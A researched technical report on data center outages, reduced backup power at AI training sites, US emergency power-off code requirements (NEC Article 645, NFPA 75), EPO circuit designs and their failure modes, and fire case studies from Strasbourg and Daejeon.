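More than 800 owners and operators responded to the Uptime Institute's latest survey, in April and May 2026. Of those who answered the question about outages, 47% reported an "impactful" one in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. About one in ten of these outages was serious or severe.

Power was the main cause of the most recent impactful outage for 56% of the operators affected. Cooling and network failures came next and together made up about a quarter. Power's share was 45% in 2025, but Donnellan and colleagues think that figure was unusually low and the 2026 one may be a return to normal. The 11-point rise could also be chance, because only 96 operators answered in 2025 and 85 in 2026.

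"Power" here means the owner's equipment. The institute does not count grid failures as a cause, because it expects a data center to have its own supply. If the grid fails and a generator doesn't start, the institute attributes the outage to the generator. In a separate 2026 survey, operators who had suffered major power-related IT outages could choose up to three causes. They most often named the UPS (39%), followed by transfer switches (34%) and generators (28%).

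So the equipment that owners buy to prevent outages is involved in many of the outages they still have. This is partly because a grid failure at a site with good backup stops the computers only if some of the backup fails too, and surveys don't count the outages that a UPS prevented. But complexity also creates more ways to fail, and adding equipment helps only so much when people cause so many of the problems. In the 2026 survey, 89% of operators who had an impactful incident said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

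Outages are also getting more expensive. Among 77 operators who estimated the full cost of a significant, serious or severe outage, 52% put it between $100,000 and $1 million and 19% above $1 million. The share reporting at least $100,000 rose from 57% to 71% in a year. These figures include lost business and damage to reputation as well as repairs, so they describe data centers whose customers are affected by outages.

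### AI sites with less backup

A training cluster may have no such customers, and some AI operators have decided that it doesn't need the usual protection. The best-documented case is Fairwater Atlanta, a Microsoft site that began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The company chose the location partly for its reliable grid supply, so it can "forgo traditional resiliency approaches for the GPU fleet", according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). GPUs (graphics processing units) are the processors that do the AI calculations. The approaches Microsoft lists are on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution.

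Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimated in July 2026 that the site had 636 megawatts of power for its computers and that OpenAI was probably a user.

Microsoft says the site is capable of "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability (53 minutes of downtime a year) for the price of 99.9% (8.8 hours). Microsoft made this claim about the design within weeks of the site's opening, and testing it would take years of operation.

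Under the Uptime Institute's definitions, the GPU halls would not reach even Tier I, which includes a UPS and an engine generator. The institute clarified the need for on-site generation in a 2018 update. Yet Microsoft expects 99.99% availability from these halls, the same figure Siemens lists for Tier IV. Microsoft's expectation relies on the grid rarely failing, whereas a Tier describes what happens at the site when the grid does fail.

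The halls are probably more exposed to brief dips in voltage than to long blackouts. Without a UPS, the servers' power supplies can keep them running for only about 20 milliseconds. Microsoft has energy storage on the site, which it describes as a way to smooth the power swings of large training jobs. Whether that storage could also keep the GPUs running through a dip depends on its size and where it connects.

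Leaving out the second cord makes a shutdown simpler. Microsoft's rows of racks draw about 1.36 megawatts each, so a 100-megawatt load would fill about 74 rows. If each row has one supply breaker, a shutdown would mean opening about 74 breakers, compared with about 1,740 circuits for the same load in racks with four feeds each.

Microsoft's statement covers only the GPU fleet, and the rest of the site still seems to have conventional backup. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, describe each Fairwater as a pair of buildings. One holds the GPUs and draws about 300 megawatts. The other is a standard 48-megawatt facility for storage and ordinary processors (CPUs). They also describe a planned larger version with twice the CPU and storage capacity and twice as many diesel generators. The generators most likely serve the storage and CPUs, which would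 mean Microsoft backs up roughly 14% of the load. They may also supply network equipment or some of the cooling.

This is close to half of a fail-to-off design. If the grid fails, the GPUs stop almost at once unless on-site energy storage keeps them running, and the systems holding saved data stay powered. But if someone withdraws permission for the GPUs to run while the grid is healthy, they keep running until someone disconnects them.

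Other companies besides Microsoft also accept less backup. Donnellan and colleagues report in their outage analysis that developers built some large training sites quickly, using designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, with relatively low resiliency. The Uptime Institute also cites Verrus, a Google spin-off whose data center designs focus on software and batteries instead of generators.

But the same 2026 outage analysis also reports a more recent trend toward Tier III for AI training sites. One reason may be that training runs already stop and restart when computer parts fail, and these interruptions become more troublesome as clusters grow. A power or cooling failure would add another interruption and could waste a lot of expensive work, even if no customer noticed. The institute says inference (running a finished model for its users) clearly needs high resiliency, so a site that does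 both training and inference has less freedom to save money on backup.

Microsoft wants more reliability at a planned 2.67-gigawatt AI campus in West Texas, where it requires 99.999%, according to Malik (2026) in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. The developer allowed extra engineering time to achieve this, so power delivery will begin in 2028 instead of 2027. This requirement may be consistent with the Atlanta design, because an owner who leaves out the UPS needs a more reliable supply. Microsoft may want the power plant to provide the reliability that batteries in the building would otherwise add.

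Sites that generate their own power have a particular reason to keep backup. In July 2026, a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Without the generators, the site would have lost all power because it had no grid connection.

Actual uptime at some AI sites may be far below any of these targets. A person involved in financing data centers told Malik that some had uptime closer to 80%, or about 73 days of downtime a year. This is one anonymous estimate, but Malik's other interviews suggest how equipment problems could contribute. The rapid power swings of AI training wear out equipment, and the batteries operators installed to absorb those swings have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks.

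## What NEC Article 645 and NFPA 75 require

Backup power keeps a computer room running through a blackout, but also when firefighters want the power off. Two US documents deal with this problem. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code (NEC) covers wiring in rooms for information technology equipment, and NFPA 75 covers fire protection for the equipment and the rooms. The codes do not always require an emergency power-off (EPO) button, although most people in electrical design associate one with data centers, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No*.

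### How the two documents become law

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes both documents. They have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. The local official or body that enforces the code, called the authority having jurisdiction, then decides whether a building complies and approves any exceptions. It also approves locations and procedures where either document requires them to be "approved."

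TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010) predicted that local governments would need one to three years to adopt the 2011 edition of the NEC. Because of such delays, a data center under construction in 2026 may have to meet the 2023 edition or an older one.

NFPA 75 has less legal force than the NEC. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*, written when the 2005 NEC was current, says most jurisdictions do not adopt NFPA 75 and therefore cannot enforce it. UL Solutions' *NFPA 75-2024* (2024) reports that local jurisdictions do adopt it and that insurers use it to approve computer rooms. Neither source gives the number of jurisdictions that have adopted it. Even where NFPA 75 is not law, an owner may have to meet it to get insurance.

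### Why the main breaker is not enough

Firefighters at an ordinary building can trip the main breaker to remove the risk of electric shock. At a data center, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer, backup equipment may keep powering the room, and firefighters have no time to study wiring diagrams to shut it off. In EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012), the code trainer Mike Holt adds that the UPS is sometimes outside the computer room. He concedes that a disconnect control exposes the computers to accidental shutdown, but points out that a room that needs a fire crew is about to stop working anyway.

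The requirement goes back to a 1959 fire at the Pentagon, which started in an Air Force computer room that had no sprinklers. Fueled by magnetic tape, the fire burned for more than five hours and caused $30 million in damage. Richard Schlosser, a data center designer who researched the rule's history, told TechTarget that Congress then asked the NFPA to write fire rules for data centers, and that these included a kill switch. The first edition of NFPA 75 appeared in 1962, which fits his account.

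The rule was therefore written only to let someone make a room electrically safe to enter, not to stop a computation.

### The bargain in Article 645

Article 645 of the NEC is optional by its own wording. NFPA (2026), a file of proposals for the next NFPA 75 that also reproduces much of the current text, includes an explanatory note that calls the article "permissive" and says an owner may opt out even if the data center meets all the conditions for using it. The NEC's general rules are in its first four chapters, and Article 645 comes later, among the articles on special equipment. Many of the later articles bind anyone whose installation they cover, so engineers go too far when they explain Article 645's status, as they sometimes do, by saying that only the first four chapters are mandatory.

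An owner who meets those conditions can follow looser wiring rules. Many computer rooms have a raised floor with cables underneath, and cooling air often flows through the same space. Ordinary rules treat such a space as a plenum (an air-handling space), where data cables generally need a special fire rating and installers have to secure the wiring. Article 645 lets the owner use cables without the plenum rating and leave the computers' own cables unsecured. This is convenient because technicians often replace and move equipment, but it adds to the fire risk.

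Johnston (2022), in *Requirements for Dedicated IT Rooms*, summarizes the six conditions:

1. The room has a disconnecting means that complies with section 645.10.
2. It has its own heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) system. The full text also allows a shared system with dampers that close off the room's air ducts in a fire.
3. The computing and communications equipment is "listed", meaning that a recognized testing organization has certified it.
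4. Only the people who operate and maintain the equipment have access.
5. Fire-resistant construction separates the room from the rest of the building.
6. The room contains only equipment and wiring associated with its operation.

If the room fails any of these, the owner must follow the ordinary wiring rules. An owner can also choose the ordinary rules voluntarily, and then section 645.10 does not apply. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building official who posts as jar546 writes that this opt-out has let many projects avoid the EPO requirement.

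New AI halls may have less reason than older computer rooms to accept Article 645's conditions, because its main benefits concern cables under a raised floor. A hall with overhead cables and liquid cooling may not need a raised floor for air. Prefabricated data centers have their own rules in Article 646.

Inspectors do not always apply the article correctly. jar546 admits enforcing 645.10 for years on projects that might have been exempt. Some designers argued, but none pointed out that their wiring already met the ordinary rules. Some buttons may therefore have been installed because neither side knew the article was optional.

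### What the disconnect has to do

Section 645.10 requires an approved means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room, or in designated zones within it. It also requires a similar means of disconnecting the dedicated HVAC systems. This second disconnect must also close the fire and smoke dampers to keep smoke from spreading through the ducts. Lights and other non-electronic equipment can stay on.

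An owner normally complies by installing remote disconnect controls, which are usually buttons that operate breakers or heavy relays elsewhere. The controls must be in approved locations that authorized staff and emergency responders can easily reach in a fire. The controls for computers and HVAC must be grouped and labeled, and a single control may disconnect both. Since 2011 the code has explicitly allowed owners to add protection against accidental operation.

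An owner can limit how much one control shuts off by dividing a room into zones, but each zone must have an approved means of keeping fire and smoke inside it. The code does not require a control that stops more than one room, so a campus with twenty halls could comply with twenty separate disconnects and no way to stop all of them together.

The requirement to disconnect HVAC is less clear for a liquid-cooled hall. Pumps that circulate coolant through the processors don't move air or spread smoke, and 645.10 doesn't mention them. An owner would have to ask the local authority whether the pumps count as part of the HVAC system.

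### UPSs and batteries

Section 645.11 covers UPSs, which can keep a room live after its main power is cut. If a UPS is in the computer room, the disconnect must cut off its supply and output circuits and also separate its battery from the load.

The section covers only UPSs inside the room. If the UPS is elsewhere, 645.10 still requires the owner to disconnect every computer in the room, so a breaker or relay has to open between the UPS and the racks. Charles Macaulay, a Microsoft employee, has proposed extending the matching rule in NFPA 75 to UPSs in separate spaces. His proposal would also require the control to disconnect the UPS from its load, rather than disconnect the battery as the current text requires. The battery could then stay connected inside the UPS, as long as no power reached the computers.

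Small sources of up to 750 volt-amperes are exempt, including batteries built into electronic equipment. The optional batteries in NVIDIA's power rack can supply 80 kilowatts, more than 100 times that limit, so they would not qualify if an inspector treated them as a UPS. A written rule for such batteries may come later, since Macaulay's proposal includes a heading for rack-mounted battery units, marked only "Reserved".

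### The exemption for critical systems

Section 645.10(B) allows some facilities to do without remote controls. It applies to a "critical operations data system", which the code defines as one that has to run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, by the electrical engineer Matthew Danowski, quotes the definition and the five conditions that go with it:

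1. The facility has and maintains an approved procedure for cutting power and air movement in the room or zone.
2. Qualified staff are continuously available to advise emergency responders and show them how to disconnect the power.
3. A smoke detection system is in place.
4. So is an approved fire suppression system.
5. Cables under a raised floor meet specified fire-safety rules.

The first three grounds in the definition describe public functions, such as routing emergency calls. "Business continuity" is much broader. A bank or an online shop can claim it, and a company that sells access to an AI model probably can too. Danowski acknowledges that people can read the definition broadly, and advises designers to emphasize public safety and emergency management. He also expects the local authority to approve the classification, so the exemption isn't automatic.

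The claim that the computers must run continuously would be weaker for a training cluster with no outside users. It would be weaker still if the owner had left out the usual backup power, as Microsoft did for the GPU halls at Fairwater Atlanta, because the owner would already have accepted that a grid failure will stop the computers.

Holt and Danowski disagree about the scope of the exemption. Holt wrote in 2012 that it applied only to installations under Article 708, which sets much stricter rules for power systems that serve vital public functions. Danowski found no such requirement stated. The text supports Danowski, since neither the definition nor the five conditions mentions Article 708.

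An exempt facility does not need the remote control, but it must still have a way to cut the power. Staff might have to walk to several electrical rooms and open breakers in a set order, and none of the conditions limits how long this can take. That may be acceptable when staff can meet a fire crew at the door, but it could be slow in a large facility with many power paths.

To protect uptime, Section 645.27 also requires selective coordination in systems labeled "critical." This means choosing breakers so that a fault trips only the nearest one and the rest of the system keeps running.

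An older exception covers "integrated electrical systems" under Article 685, which need an orderly shutdown because a sudden loss of power would be dangerous. Nuclear plants and paper mills are the usual examples. Most data centers would have difficulty qualifying on safety grounds, because an abrupt stop may corrupt data or waste work but seldom endangers anyone in the building. Before 2011, however, some local authorities granted exemptions because a shutdown would have severe financial consequences, if the owner could show that another method met the same safety objectives.

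### How the industry won the 2011 change

Until the 2011 edition, Article 645 required rooms that used it to have their disconnect controls at the principal exit doors. This was convenient for firefighters but put the controls within reach of anyone leaving the room. Ken Brill, founder of the Uptime Institute, called an unwanted emergency power-off (EPO) shutdown "a corporate heart attack".

Some very large companies had already tried and failed to get the NFPA to change the rule. In 2007 a group from the Uptime Institute and AFCOM, an association of data center managers, tried a different approach. Its members researched the origin of the requirement, found contacts within the NFPA and traveled around the country to persuade members of the code panel. One of them, Tom Roberts, managed a healthcare data center that had twice lost power through its EPO system.

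The group had to persuade the fire service, which regarded the button as a lifesaving measure. Schlosser told TechTarget that giving up the switch at the door was "a big deal" for firefighters, who saw the change as a step backward for safety. As alternatives, the group suggested that a data center could keep a trained supervisor on duty at all hours to meet the fire crew and shut the room down, or put the control in a locked room accessible to firefighters but not the public.

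Both ideas went into the 2011 code, which let an owner negotiate the location of the controls with the local authority and let a critical facility omit them if it met the stricter conditions. The last opportunity to object to the proposal was at an NFPA meeting in June 2010, and TechTarget expected the change to reach most data centers in 2013 or 2014.

The campaigners had an obvious commercial interest, but the exemption does require staff, smoke detection and fire suppression. A well-trained person may help a fire crew more than a button whose effects nobody has checked. However, that person has to be present and able to act, while anyone who can reach a button at the door can press it.

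### What changed in 2026

The 2026 edition reorganized Article 645 without making its disconnect requirement stricter. It moved the six conditions from section 645.4 to 645.5 and updated their references to other parts of the code. NFPA (2024), the code panel's record of its late revisions, shows that the panel then deleted section 645.4 as redundant. This did not repeal the conditions, because by that stage the section contained only a list of references to other articles. In the exemption for critical systems, the panel corrected references and left the five conditions in place.

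The earlier text permitted the article as a whole to provide alternative wiring methods, whereas the new sentence permits the alternative methods themselves. An inspector might therefore claim that the rest of the article is no longer optional, but jar546 concludes that owners can still opt out. Stanley Kaufman of the firm CableSafe seems to agree, because his proposed update to the explanatory note in NFPA 75 cites the new sentence and keeps the statement that opting out is allowed.

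The panel also changed two definitions. It stopped limiting the definition of "remote disconnect control" to Article 645 because it intends to use the term elsewhere in the code. The term means an electric device and circuit that operates a disconnecting means through a relay or equivalent. In a working draft, NFPA (2024) revised the definition of "information technology equipment" to make clear that it includes communications equipment.

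### What NFPA 75 adds

NFPA 75 has its own disconnect rule, in section 11.4.5 of the current (2024) edition. Its wording is nearly the same as the NEC's, but it applies regardless of how the owner wires the room. An owner who opts out of Article 645 may still need a disconnect if the local government has adopted NFPA 75 or the insurer requires it.

NFPA 75's exemption is wider, however. Any room can omit remote controls if it meets five conditions much like those in the NEC, and the owner doesn't have to show that the system is critical. If the room uses Article 645's wiring rules, the NEC's narrower exemption also applies.

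The standard also requires an automatic shutdown when a gaseous total flooding system releases its gas. Some computer rooms have these systems, which fill the room with a gas that puts out fires without wetting the equipment. Power to all electronic equipment must go off when the gas is released, unless the risk considerations in Chapter 4 show a need for continuous power. Danowski's article cites this rule as 8.4.2.1, its number in the 2013 edition. The same requirement is 9.4.2.1 in the 2024 edition.

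Cutting the power matters because an electrical fault can reignite a fire after the gas has put it out. For facilities that cannot turn the power off, an annex recommends using the gas concentrations meant for fires in live electrical equipment and maintaining them long enough for someone to find and isolate the fault. The owner must post signs at every entrance to the area, warning that the equipment will stay live after a gas release or after someone disconnects the main supply.

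Chapter 4 tells the owner to weigh the danger to people against the need for continuous service and the financial loss from an interruption. Danowski recommends documenting the analysis and, where NFPA 75 is law, getting the local authority's approval. But Lee Kaiser, who works for the fire protection contractor ORR Protection Systems, wrote in a January 2026 proposal that he had never worked on a data center project where anyone discussed the fire risk assessment. If his experience is common, some facilities may keep their power on during a gas release without the analysis that is supposed to justify it.

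In rooms with sprinklers, the annex stresses that the power should be off before water reaches the equipment. Where trained staff are present, it assumes they will usually have time to cut the power by hand. Elsewhere, it recommends automatic detection that turns the equipment off as quickly as possible. This is only advice, because the annexes are not part of the requirements.

Most of the changes that UL Solutions identifies in the 2024 edition concern immersion cooling and batteries, and none alters the disconnect rules. The edition also raised its maximum equipment voltage to 1,000 volts, to match the NEC, so it covers racks supplied with 800-volt direct current.

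The next edition of NFPA 75 could affect AI sites more. Health Facilities Management's *NFPA weekly update* lists it as the 2028 edition, with a first draft meeting on April 28, 2026. Kaiser has proposed requiring a gas system in any room with two or more racks that each need at least 50 kilowatts. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, at up to 230 kilowatts, far exceed that threshold. If the committee accepts the proposal and keeps the power-off rule, most new AI halls under the standard would have to cut power automatically when the gas is released, or justify an exception.

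### Practice outside the US

Many other countries base their wiring rules on the international standard IEC 60364, which calls for emergency switching wherever someone may need to cut the supply to remove an unexpected danger. Britain's wiring rules are similar. Neither has an equivalent of Article 645's offer of relaxed wiring rules in exchange for a means of disconnecting power, so whether a computer room has an EPO button depends more on the designer's risk assessment and local fire rules.

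### What the codes leave to the owner

The table shows how the US rules combine. It leaves out the Article 685 exception and any extra local requirements.

| Situation | Must someone be able to cut power to the whole room? | Must there be a button or other remote control? |
|---|---|---|
| The room uses Article 645's wiring rules | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the system is critical and meets the five conditions | Yes, by an approved procedure | No |
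| The room opts out of Article 645, but NFPA 75 applies | Yes | Yes, unless it meets NFPA 75's own five conditions |
| Neither applies | Only through the ordinary disconnects for the building and its equipment | No |

In the last case, the NEC's general rules still apply, including the requirement for a means of disconnecting the conductors that supply a building. EC&M's *TIA Proposed for 2026 NEC Regarding Disconnecting Means* (2026) reports a proposal to change where this disconnect must be. But opening the disconnect would not stop computers that have backup power.

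None of these rules requires a facility to fail to "off". Holt describes the common disconnect as a normally open button that operates a relay or trips breakers when pressed. Such a circuit is often energize-to-trip, meaning that it needs power to work. Section 9.2.7 of NFPA 75 addresses this weakness, the main one in the design, by requiring the fire alarm panel to monitor that power. If the power is lost, a warning appears at a staffed location, but the computers keep running, and someone has to repair the circuit or shut them down another way.

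The disconnect rules do not prohibit a de-energize-to-trip circuit with a holding signal. Such a circuit could comply with 645.10 if firefighters could reach a control that interrupted the signal, and if that control also shut down the room's ventilation and closed its dampers.

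## How emergency power-off circuits work and how they have failed

An emergency power-off (EPO) button is part of a low-voltage control circuit that operates breakers, UPSs and cooling equipment elsewhere in the building. The button does not carry the computers' current. Each piece of equipment needs its own connection to the circuit, so one missing or broken connection can leave part of a room running after someone presses the button.

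### From the button to the breakers

The manual for Liebert's FPC, a cabinet that distributes power to computers, shows a simple emergency power-off circuit. Pressing the button operates a 24-volt relay, which applies voltage to a shunt trip, a coil that opens the cabinet's main input breaker when it receives voltage. Everything downstream then loses power. In a room with several such cabinets, one button typically has to shut down all of them.

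A room with a UPS and its own cooling needs more connections. A press there should have these effects:

1. A contact in the button changes state and operates a control relay, which passes the signal to many devices at once.
2. The breakers that feed the racks open.
3. The UPS shuts off its inverter and static bypass, and a breaker disconnects its battery.
4. The dedicated cooling loses power, as Article 645 requires where it applies.
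5. Fire and smoke dampers close. In many of them, a motor holds the damper open against a spring, so a loss of power closes it.

The breakers open in a fraction of a second, while the dampers may take longer. The UPS battery is easy to overlook. Nova Electric's *Emergency Power Off (EPO) Option for Galaxy Series UPS Systems* explains that when a room's EPO cuts the supply to a UPS, the UPS responds as it would to a blackout and keeps the computers running. Nova therefore offers a battery circuit breaker that the EPO signal also trips. The generators will also start if the EPO opens a breaker upstream of the transfer switch.

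A tripped breaker normally stays open until someone resets it, so a successful EPO leaves the processors without power and unable to restart by themselves. That meets most of the requirements for a halted state. But the computers stop without saving their work, and TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* warns that this can extend the downtime.

### Shunt trips and undervoltage releases

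An undervoltage release works the opposite way from a shunt trip. Its coil holds back a spring while it has voltage, and the spring opens the breaker when the voltage is lost. The button can be normally open, so that pressing it closes the contact, or normally closed, so that pressing it opens the contact.

MTE's *Emergency Power Off* (2022), a power equipment manufacturer's guide, describes two ways to pair an emergency button with a device that trips the breaker. The traditional circuit uses a normally open button and a shunt trip. MTE says this circuit is not fail-safe, because a loss of control power, a loose wire or a blown fuse can each disable it, possibly weeks or months before anyone needs it. The alternative uses a normally closed button and an undervoltage release, so the same faults open the breaker.

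A designer can also combine the two by putting a relay between the button and the coil. The table shows how three faults affect each circuit, assuming one supply feeds the whole control circuit.

| Button and coil | The wire to the button breaks | The button's two wires touch | The control supply dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally open, shunt trip | Computers stay on, button useless | Computers go off | Computers stay on, button useless |
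| Normally closed, undervoltage release | Computers go off | Computers stay on, button useless | Computers go off |
| Normally closed, shunt trip | Computers go off | Computers stay on, button useless | Computers stay on, button useless |
| Normally open, undervoltage release | Computers stay on, button useless | Computers go off | Computers go off |

A normally closed button is not enough to make an EPO fail-safe, because the button only determines what happens when its own wiring fails. The response to a failed power supply depends on the coil, and a shunt trip needs power to open the breaker.

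The traditional circuit can also cause unwanted stops. In NANOG's *History of the EPO (Emergency Power Off)* (2007), a discussion among network operators, one participant recalled an EPO breaker that a short circuit would trip just as a deliberate signal would. An undervoltage release can also fail to work when needed if its mechanism sticks, as the relays at Salem did.

The main drawback of the undervoltage release is that it opens the breaker during brief voltage dips as well as real losses. MTE's remedy is a direct-current coil with a storage capacitor, which can keep the breaker closed for 15 seconds, long enough for standby generators to take over (typically 10 seconds). If the capacitor is on the supply side of the button, pressing the button still opens the breaker immediately, because it disconnects the coil from both the capacitor and the supply. A longer loss of control power will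 open the breaker unless the owner also feeds the circuit from the UPS.

### Which circuit data centers use

Data centers seem to use the shunt trip most often. This circuit needs power to act, so if its control power fails, the off switch doesn't work and the equipment stays on. MTE calls the shunt trip the traditional design, Liebert's manual describes it, and Mike Holt's account of a normally open button fits it. NFPA 75 also requires the fire alarm panel to monitor the control power, which makes most sense for this kind of circuit. This evidence comes from manuals and guides, not from a count of installed circuits.

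Newer equipment for AI racks offers the same arrangement. ABB's *Powering the AI Revolution* advertises breakers with shunt trips that can cut power to a liquid-cooled rack as soon as a sensor detects a cooling failure. The owner wants the rack off then, to save the hardware, but the shunt trip's coil still needs voltage to open the breaker.

The traditional circuit makes sense for an owner who mainly fears outages. MTE describes it as rugged, fairly cheap and not prone to accidental tripping, and says the fail-safe version may be undesirable where the equipment is sensitive to outages or slow to restart. Both are true of many data centers. If the button doesn't work, someone may still be able to open the breakers by hand, as long as the electrical rooms are safe to enter.

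Owners can reduce the weakness without changing the coil by adding a supervision relay. The relay passes a current through the trip circuit, too small to operate the coil, and raises an alarm if the current stops. The alarm alerts staff to a fault they might otherwise miss, but the button will not work until someone repairs the circuit.

### Safeguards against accidental presses

Many computer rooms have had two buttons near the exit, one to unlock the door and an emergency power-off (EPO) button to turn off everything in the room. TechTarget says accidental EPO presses have historically been a major cause of data center outages, usually because someone mistook the button for the door release. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017), a talk for engineers, calls the button "infamous" for the same reason. The electrical code has allowed owners to put it elsewhere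 since 2011, but according to the talk, older installations remain.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Effect in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-up cover, preferably with an alarm | Bumps, and presses by people looking for the door release | Adds a second or so |
| Delay, or a button that must be held down | Brief accidental presses | Adds several seconds, and a faulty timer may block the shutdown |
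| Two buttons that must be pressed together | A mistake with one button | Fails if either contact sticks |
| Key switch | Use by anyone without the key | Fails if nobody can find the key |
| Locked control room | Use by passers-by and most staff | Adds the time needed to find the room and unlock it |
| Bypass switch | Any shutdown from the button while the bypass is on | The button does nothing until someone removes the bypass |

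Of these measures, only the cover leaves both the circuit and the emergency procedure almost unchanged. If someone opens it by mistake, its alarm warns them before they press the button. TechTarget recommends a transparent cover and a clear label, which also help firefighters who have never been in the building.

A delay of a few seconds matters little when a fire has been burning for minutes, but the timer is another part that can fail. Requiring two buttons reduces reliability more, because both must work (a two-out-of-two arrangement), which roughly doubles the chance that a faulty contact will prevent a shutdown. Keys and locked rooms don't change the circuit, but they make the shutdown depend on a particular person being present or on firefighters knowing where to go.

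Some owners also connect the EPO to the fire alarm panel, so that an alarm cuts the power before the sprinklers release water, without anyone having to press the button. A false alarm can then stop the computers, so the owner needs reliable detectors as well as a well-protected button.

### Unwanted shutdowns

Tom Roberts, one of the campaigners for the 2011 code change, had his two EPO outages at the healthcare company Trinity Information Services. According to TechTarget, the first outage came on Easter Sunday 2003, when the data center was new and staff were starting to bring clinical applications online. Roberts then persuaded the local fire authority to let him leave the system in bypass. But because of a mistake in the building's drawings, he didn't know about a wiring loop that went around the bypass. The second outage followed in 2008.

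TechTarget does not say what caused either shutdown or how long the outages lasted, so the case shows little about the consequences of pressing the button by mistake. It is better evidence that owners can be wrong about how an EPO is wired. This owner believed for years that the EPO was disabled and learned otherwise only because of an outage. A similar mistake in another building's drawings could lead everyone to believe that a disconnected button worked.

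An official responsible for code decisions at a data center in Northern Virginia, who uses the online name Wingrider, reports having seen EPOs activated accidentally "many times" but never intentionally. The official was deciding whether to remove the system and argued that an accidental shutdown there could endanger people who relied on the computers. This is one person's experience, and serious fires are rare enough that a useful button might not be needed for decades. Still, this account helps explain why owners worked so hard to change the code.

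### Testing the circuit

A complete test of an EPO shuts down everything the EPO controls, so it is easiest to do before the owner installs the computers, or at least before anyone depends on them. After that, the owner has a good reason to postpone testing, and a new fault can stay hidden until the next test or fire.

Technicians can test most parts of an emergency power-off circuit separately. They can disconnect the trip coils, press the button and check that the relay responds. They can also measure the control voltage and check the coils for breaks. In a 2N data center, they can trip the breakers on one power path while the other carries the load, then test the second path another day. They might operate every breaker this way over a few weeks without stopping any servers.

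None of these tests proves that one press will open all the breakers together. A technician may confirm that a relay works and that a breaker trips, yet miss a broken wire between them. Testing can also cause an outage if the technician forgets to disconnect a coil beforehand, or disable the button if they forget to reconnect it afterward.

An EPO test becomes less useful once a data center expands. Wingrider's data center was doubling its power density from 50 to 100 watts per square foot, which meant more distribution units, generators and batteries. Each new unit may need a connection to the EPO, and even a complete test done before the upgrade can't show whether an installer missed one.

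In the NANOG discussion, one participant asked how people had wired their "functional (as opposed to decorative)" emergency power-off buttons, which suggests that some network engineers doubted whether all their buttons worked. He may have been joking, but a disconnected button looks the same as a working one until someone tests it.

### Strasbourg, 2021

A fire broke out on March 10, 2021, at the Strasbourg site of the French cloud company OVHcloud, which had four buildings in operation there. The fire began almost simultaneously in a UPS and in the lead-acid batteries connected to it, which were in a separate room. Nobody was hurt, but the fire destroyed one building, SBG2, and four of the 12 rooms in another. About 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the worst point.

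In its *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), BEA-RI, the French office that investigates industrial accidents, reconstructed the attempt to cut the power but did not determine the cause of the fire.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | The fire alarm goes off |
| 00:58 | The order to cut the site's power goes out |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive and see electric arcs in the UPS area |
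| 01:13 | OVHcloud staff cut SBG2's backup power |
| 01:28 | Staff cut backup power in the other three buildings |
| 01:50 | The grid operator cuts the site's supply from a substation elsewhere |
| 02:14 | SBG2 is completely on fire, and parts of it are still live |
| 02:30 | BEA-RI's estimate of when the site became electrically safe |
| 03:28 | The time from which BEA-RI's chronology shows no current on the site |

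BEA-RI estimates that isolation took 92 minutes from the order, but the fire service's report suggests it took at least two and a half hours. According to an extract on the NANOG mailing list, firefighters recorded the disconnection at 03:28 and said the inverters were still live then.

Staff had no site-wide cut-off that they could easily reach during a fire. The site's own substations were too close to the burning buildings. Before its crew arrived, the grid operator had also ruled out working on the substation that fed SBG2, because it belonged to OVHcloud. The crew therefore had to arrange a remote disconnection at the upstream substation, which cut both of the site's 20-kilovolt lines.

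The generators added to the delay because they would start automatically if grid power was lost, so OVHcloud's staff had to disable them before the grid operator could safely cut the supply. The batteries then kept equipment live for roughly 20 more minutes, and nobody on the site knew exactly how long they would last. BEA-RI concluded that redundant supplies and backup generators can hinder firefighters if the owner has no emergency procedure and no simple way to disable them.

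The delay was dangerous because firefighters could not use large amounts of water while the building was live. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* quotes the firefighters' report of arcs more than a meter long around the outside door of the UPS area. But cutting the power sooner might not have saved SBG2. BEA-RI also blames the lack of automatic extinguishers, a weak water supply and a building design that let smoke reach every floor within 15 minutes. Firefighters had to wait for a pump boat, which arrived at about 03:00.

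The Strasbourg site had no general cut-off, so the fire there was not a case of an EPO button failing. It is better evidence of what happens when an owner builds several ways to keep computers running but no single way to stop them. BEA-RI recommended emergency shutdown procedures that staff rehearse, and said it is good practice to involve the fire service.

In its reply, OVH (2022) said it was introducing procedures for cutting the power quickly and had rewritten its electrical documents so that firefighters could follow them. It was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that a fire in one zone need not stop customers' computers in another. Zone controls may make staff more willing to cut the power, because each cut would stop fewer computers.

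### Daejeon, 2025

When a data center in Pangyo, South Korea, caught fire in 2022, responders cut all power before spraying water. The Asia Business Daily reports that they did this to prevent electrical leakage. The servers shut down once the UPS stopped powering them, which interrupted the service.

That fire led the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for the South Korean government, to start moving lithium-ion batteries from its Daejeon server rooms to the basement. On September 26, 2025, a battery caught fire during the move, and the fire destroyed hundreds of terabytes of government data. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper from South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, reports that all 709 government systems at the site stopped and that full recovery took 95 days.

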